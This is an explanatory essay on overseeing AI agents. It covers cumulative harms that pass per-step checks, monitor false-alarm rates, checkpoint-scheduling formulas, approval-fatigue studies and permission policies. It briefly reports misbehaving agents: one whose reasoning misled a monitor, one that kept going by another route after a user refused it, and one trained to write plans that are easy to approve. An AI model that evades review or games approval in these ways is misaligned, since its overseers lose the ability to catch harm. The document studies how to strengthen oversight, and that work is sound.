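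These were all constructed tests. The loan data rewarded discrimination, and the coding model was first told to act like a bad programmer so that training could improve it. The tests are good evidence that harm can get past checks on each step, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work. The clearest case from real use is Anthropic's office vending machine, which lost money through a series of sales that no single customer would have found alarming.

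The table compares what a reviewer would see at the final action with what would reveal the problem.

| Case | What the final action looks like | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Code with trivial tests | The code passes every test | Tests that somebody else wrote |
| Loan decision | An ordinary acceptance or refusal | The same application with a different nationality |
| Blocked camera | The camera records nothing wrong | Looking into the hole from another angle |
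| Vending machine | An ordinary sale | The month's accounts |
| Benefit deductions | A $240 deduction | The household's total |

A reviewer who examined only the final action would probably miss all five. But in the first and third cases, an independent test of the result would be enough, without anyone reading the agent's steps. Final review therefore fails partly because reviewers use evidence that the agent produced or could influence. The loan decision is harder, because one refusal looks much like another until somebody runs the comparison. These examples can't show how often the problem occurs, since researchers chose most of them to make it visible.

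### Running totals

The deductions are the simplest problem to fix. If the office also required review once a household's deductions passed $1,000 in a year, the harness would stop the fifth one, which would bring the total to $1,200. The household would have lost $960 by then instead of $9,600.

The Irish cases suggest that the office should keep one total per household, whichever agent, employee or department makes the deduction. Otherwise it will repeat Ireland's mistake of counting each developer separately. The harness also has to add each new deduction to the total before the deduction goes out. At one Irish bog, peat extraction began in 1994 below the 50-hectare threshold and had already passed it when somebody asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment.

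A running total would produce a false alarm for every legitimate repayment plan above $1,000. The office can limit this to one alarm per plan by letting the caseworker approve the whole plan when the alarm first sounds. She would then decide once on the full $9,600, and the harness would stop the agent again only if it tried to take more.

Information is harder to add up, because two facts may identify a patient while 50 others reveal nothing. Differential privacy, which adds random noise to published statistics, does provide a total. If each release uses $\varepsilon$ of a privacy budget, $k$ releases use at most $k\varepsilon$. But the benefits agent needs one family's exact wages, and noise would make them useless. The office could at least count the kinds of record the agent has opened about a household and require approval before it opens a new kind.

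### Limits set in advance

Some combinations of facts are easier to prevent than to detect. The office could block the agent from searching maps once it has read a household's bank records, or restrict the draft finding to dates and amounts of income. Neither limit requires a reviewer to notice what three facts imply together.

Limits should also depend on the household's circumstances, much as the Irish thresholds should have depended on how sensitive the land was. A $240 deduction does more harm to a family that pays its rent from the benefit than to one with savings. A lower limit for the first family would cause more interruptions, but it would also catch smaller mistakes that could do that family serious harm.

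Commitments are the hardest to cover, because an agent can lose an option by doing nothing. A missed deadline involves no tool call, so it never triggers a checkpoint that depends on one. The caseworker could list the important deadlines when she approves the plan and have the harness alert her a few days before each. This would protect only the options she thought of in advance, and an unusual case may have others.

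### Reviewing and keeping the whole history

A review of the full trajectory can catch combinations that nobody foresaw. To prevent harm, it would have to happen before the consequential action, and perhaps also at intervals before that. It could still miss the deductions if the agent made each one as a separate task, because each trajectory would then contain only one $240 payment. To catch this kind of harm, the reviewer needs the household's history across tasks.

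False alarms would be common even with a fairly good monitor. If one case in 100 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80 percent of the harmful cases while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others, then 10,000 cases produce 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is correct. Showing the monitor more of the agent's history also doesn't always improve its judgement, because the agent's own reasoning can mislead the monitor, as it did in Anthropic's security incidents.

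A full history is itself a privacy risk because it puts the parking charges, the unpaid leave and the hospital's address in one place, where a curious employee or a thief could read them. The office would create the combined disclosure it wanted to prevent for every household it investigated, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Most checks do not need that much detail. A running total needs only dates and amounts, and a check on access needs only the kinds of record the agent opened. The log could link to the bank records instead of copying them, and reading the originals could require separate permission. But if the bank later corrects a record, the log will no longer show what the agent saw, and the household may need that evidence for an appeal. The office could keep a locked copy of the records used in any decision against a household until the appeal deadline passes, and delete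 the rest when it closes the case.

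## How often to check when a reviewer's attention is limited

A caseworker who did every check suggested so far would test the flag, approve the plan, read the letters, answer alarms from the running totals and go through the history before each suspension. She has limited time, and she will probably do the last check of the day less carefully than the first. The office has to decide how many checks she should do, and what to do about the steps she won't see.

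### A model of when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the number of checks as a trade-off between interrupting the user and redoing spoiled work. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a trip or copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end. Checking every step also had little appeal, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

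The participants usually dealt with mistakes in four stages:

1. *Confirmation*: the user compares the result with what they wanted.
2. *Diagnosis*: if the result is wrong, the user goes back through the steps to find the first bad one.
3. *Correction*: the user tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. *Redoing*: the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

The model gives each stage a time and each step a probability of success. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$. If the next check comes at step $j$, the expected time to finish the task is:

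$$T(i,j)=t_{\text{confirm}}+P_{ij}V(j)+\sum_{m=i+1}^{j}Q_{im}\left[D_{im}+t_{\text{correct}}+R_{mj}+V(m-1)\right]$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the chance that every step since the last check is right, and $Q_{im}$ is the chance that step $m$ is the first wrong one. $D_{im}$ is the time the user needs to find that step, and $R_{mj}$ is the time the agent needs to redo the work from there to step $j$. $V(k)$ is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed everything up to step $k$. The user always checks the last step, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

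The resulting schedule is often uneven. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the algorithm scheduled more checks around four steps that each had a 75 percent chance of success. When every step was at most 70 percent reliable, it scheduled a check after nearly every one. When every step was 99 percent reliable, it scheduled a single check at the end.

### What happened when people used it

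Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Tasks took 13.54 percent less time with the intermediate checks, an average of 229 seconds compared with 265. Thirty-nine of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

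Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent's error came early and by about 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Each check was 38 percent shorter on average because people had to consider only the most recent steps.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit a little, because six of each person's seven trials contained an error, while at the accuracy rates in the model about a third of the tasks would have had none. The experiment also didn't test other schedules on people, such as a check after every step, and seven short tasks are too few to show what happens when a reviewer tires.

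### A rule of thumb

A simpler calculation captures most of the trade-off. Suppose a check takes $c$ seconds, each step fails with probability $p$, and redoing a step takes $r$ seconds. If the user checks every $n$ steps, checking costs $c/n$ seconds per step. An error falls on average about halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about $n/2$ steps. The cost per step is therefore roughly:

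$$C(n)=\frac{c}{n}+\frac{prn}{2}$$

More frequent checks raise the first term, and less frequent checks raise the second. The total is lowest where the slope, $-c/n^2+pr/2$, is zero:

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{pr}}$$

If a check takes 30 seconds, the failure rate is 2 percent and redoing a step takes 15 seconds, the best interval between checks is about 14 steps. The table applies these numbers to a 200-step task.

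| When the user checks | Number of checks | Checking time | Redoing time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 200 | 100 min | 0.5 min | 100.5 min |
| Every 7 steps | About 29 | 14.3 min | 3.5 min | 17.8 min |
| Every 14 steps | About 14 | 7.1 min | 7 min | 14.1 min |
| Every 28 steps | About 7 | 3.6 min | 14 min | 17.6 min |
| Only at the end | 1 | 0.5 min | 100 min | 100.5 min |

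Both extremes are about seven times as slow as the best interval, but an office doesn't need to get the interval exactly right, because halving or doubling it adds only about 25 percent to the total time. Even if the agent improved enough to cut its failure rate by three quarters, from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, the best interval would only double.

Most of the time spent redoing work is the agent's. Zhou and colleagues count it because their user waits for the agent to finish. A caseworker who can work on another file in the meantime loses less time, so she can check less often.

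### Harm that the agent cannot redo

The formula counts every mistake as lost time. Suppose the benefits agent writes to the wrong employer at step 9, and the caseworker finds the error at the next check, at step 14. That is soon enough by the formula's standard, but redoing the step does not recall the letter.

Raising $r$ doesn't solve the problem. If the office counted each failed step as an hour lost, the formula would give an interval of less than one step, and the caseworker would have to check every database query to catch one letter. An average interval doesn't work here because the check has to come before a particular action.

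For that action, the office can compare the cost of one check with the harm it is likely to prevent. A check is worthwhile if

$$qdH>c$$

where $q$ is the chance that the action is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the reviewer notices, and $H$ is the harm, in the same units as the cost of the check. Suppose 2 in 100 letters are wrong, the caseworker notices half of those, and 30 seconds of her time costs 30 cents. Checking a letter is then worthwhile if a wrong one does more than $30 of harm. The household bears most of that harm, so the office has to count it as if it were its own.

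Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that time is the only cost in their model. They suggest studying the effect of requiring checks before high-stakes actions, no matter how accurate the agent seems.

### How many dangerous commands people stop

The simple formula also assumes that a reviewer notices every error. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test of this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request.

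The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. Claude Code's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The automated check performed equally well throughout the session.

This approval fatigue would affect the benefits office quickly. At 14 checks per case, a caseworker would answer her fiftieth request during her fourth case. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about five in six of the dangerous commands even when fresh. Cutting the number of requests would help, but would not make people good at spotting dangerous commands.

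The testers added little to the automated check. They stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

A reviewer who misses errors also changes the best interval. If she notices an error with probability $d$ at each check, the bad work continues for longer, and the formula becomes:

$$n^*=\sqrt{\frac{c}{pr\left(\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{2}\right)}}$$

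With the earlier numbers, the best interval falls from 14 steps to about 8 if the reviewer notices half the errors, and to about 3 if she notices one in ten. Under the formula, she would therefore check more often as she noticed fewer errors, which would tire her further. The formula doesn't account for fatigue, so an office shouldn't use it to set the workload of someone who is already missing most errors.

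### Real sessions, and reasons for doubt

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

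Both comparisons call for caution. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers had no stake in the code, unlike a developer whose own work is at risk. The company also did not report how often auto mode blocked safe commands in the study, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

The real sessions have a different weakness, because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. People who choose manual approval may do riskier work. Both percentages also cover only flagged sessions. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't be used to estimate how much harm it prevents.

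Other figures from the company suggest that inattention also occurs outside the experiment. Sixty-two percent of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, with automatic approval a factor in 80 and uninformative requests in 31. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. Because the reports cover only problems, they don't show how often review works.

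### Independent experiments

People have done better in two smaller studies by researchers outside the large AI companies. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests. Half the requests were unsafe, many only because of earlier steps. In one, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file with an ordinary name that it had filled with raw invoice rows.

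Each volunteer used one of four versions of the request.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

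Better information roughly halved unsafe approvals and roughly doubled review time. Only 20 people used each version, so the difference in unsafe approvals between the last two versions could be due to chance. For violations that depended on a chain of steps, those two versions each had seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a reviewer could decide about 36 requests in ten minutes from a short description, or 18 from the version organised around consequences. If 36 requests are waiting, quickly checking all of them would stop 45 percent of the unsafe ones, while carefully checking a random half would stop only about 38 percent. The careful checks would stop more only if that half contained about 60 percent or more of the unsafe requests. At least before fatigue sets in, then, checking fewer steps more carefully helps only if the office has a reasonably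 good way to choose them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who were not software professionals supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on automated review, and some set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

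The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review did. People had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed most decisions until the agent acted. They then approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules. The rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

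Approving each action did at least as well as automated review in Yan's study, which seems to contradict Anthropic's result. One likely reason is that unsafe requests were more common in the independent studies. They made up half of the requests in one and seven in 18 in the other, while each of the paid testers saw a single planted command among many routine ones. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. People may judge a short list of understandable requests reasonably well when unsafe ones are common, but be poor at finding a rare bad command in a long stream. Neither independent study lasted long enough to test fatigue.

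*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers' attention as limited. A system that asks reviewers about five actions a day may be safer than one that asks about 500, because routine requests use up attention that reviewers need for dangerous ones. This result comes from a model, so it supports limiting requests but doesn't establish how many to allow.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

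*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, argues that reviewers lose skill as well as getting tired. People who let software do a task get less practice at it, so they become less able to judge the software's work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983. Operators have to take over in the rare cases that the machine can't handle, but a reliable machine gives them little practice for those cases.

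The paper also describes how training could make the problem worse. A tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly. If the developer trains on that approval as a sign of success, the next model learns to write plans that are easy to approve, even without any intent to deceive.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's, or review related actions as a batch. Employers could also plant known errors, schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and separate reviewers from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing well.

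One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorize actions in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the harder task. The evidence for a decline within a session is good, but much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from self-reports and from other uses of AI, such as essay writing.

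The Singapore companion report is more optimistic about this problem. It would reserve human decisions for defined points and relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would also ration a reviewer's attention, but in their view a long run of good work leaves the overseer unprepared. An office that relaxes its checks should at least measure reliability independently, since a low override rate may only reflect reviewer fatigue.

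### Which steps people can judge

Reviewers may do better if they mainly see the kinds of steps they can judge. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, just over three quarters said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 percent said they did so when a request was unexpected. About two thirds said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task.

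These cues are sensible, and a person can apply them without understanding every command, but they have gaps. Of the respondents, 98.1 percent were more willing to grant read-only access, which is reasonable for source code but could let the benefits agent open the wrong family's bank records. Still, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Nearly half of the respondents said they read requests carefully, but a third admitted that they had become less careful over time. These answers probably make the respondents look more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect habit or a deadline.

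Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped sending them and continued by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. If a caseworker rejects a letter to an employer, the rejection needs to make clear whether she objects to the wording or to contacting the employer at all.

Software could help by picking out the decisions that deserve a person's attention, but it isn't yet dependable at this. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* tested eight AI models on records of 100 real coding sessions, each ending just before the user objected to something. The models had to identify the decision the user should have checked and point to the evidence. They found at least one correct piece of evidence in 34 to 55 percent of the sessions, depending on the model. Organizing the record by what the agent was asked,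 what it did and what it reported raised the range to 37 to 61 percent.

Longer records were harder for the models. Without this help, the average for three of them fell from about 67 percent on the shortest third of the records to 42 percent on the longest third. The study did not test whether human reviewers made better decisions with the models' findings, so it is evidence only about sorting and not about oversight as a whole.

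### What automated checking leaves for people

Even a very good checker can't determine what the user wants. In one of five worked cases in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, an agent's plan listed two measures of success, accuracy and recall, without saying which mattered more. The monitor flagged this to the user, who chose accuracy. The benefits office faces similar choices, such as whether to accept more overpayments to get fewer needless inquiries. A caseworker can answer such a question without looking for a hidden error, although the policy should come from someone with the authority to set it.

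People also have to handle the requests that the checker blocks. They are better suited to this than to reviewing every request, because there are fewer blocked requests and a larger share of them involve a real problem. The reviewer still needs to see the reason for the block, the original request and the likely consequence. Otherwise she has only the short description, and volunteers given only that approved more than half the unsafe requests.

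Routine human review is much less suitable for the actions that the checker allows. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the checker stops 89 percent of the dangerous ones. Only about one in 9,000 of the allowed actions is dangerous. At 30 seconds per action, a reviewer would work for about 75 hours before seeing one, and she might well approve it. The office would learn more by planting dangerous actions to test the checker and by auditing a small random sample of the actions it allows.

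High-stakes actions are an exception. Anthropic found that people were poor at reviewing commands, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Unlike the paid testers, a developer who is about to change a live database knows what is at stake and may face only one such decision that day.

Someone must also still be able to tell when the checker and the agent are both wrong. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. In the benefits office, caseworkers could investigate one household in 20 from start to finish without the agent. That would cost more than letting the agent do it, but it would keep them in practice and give the office cases to compare with the agent's.
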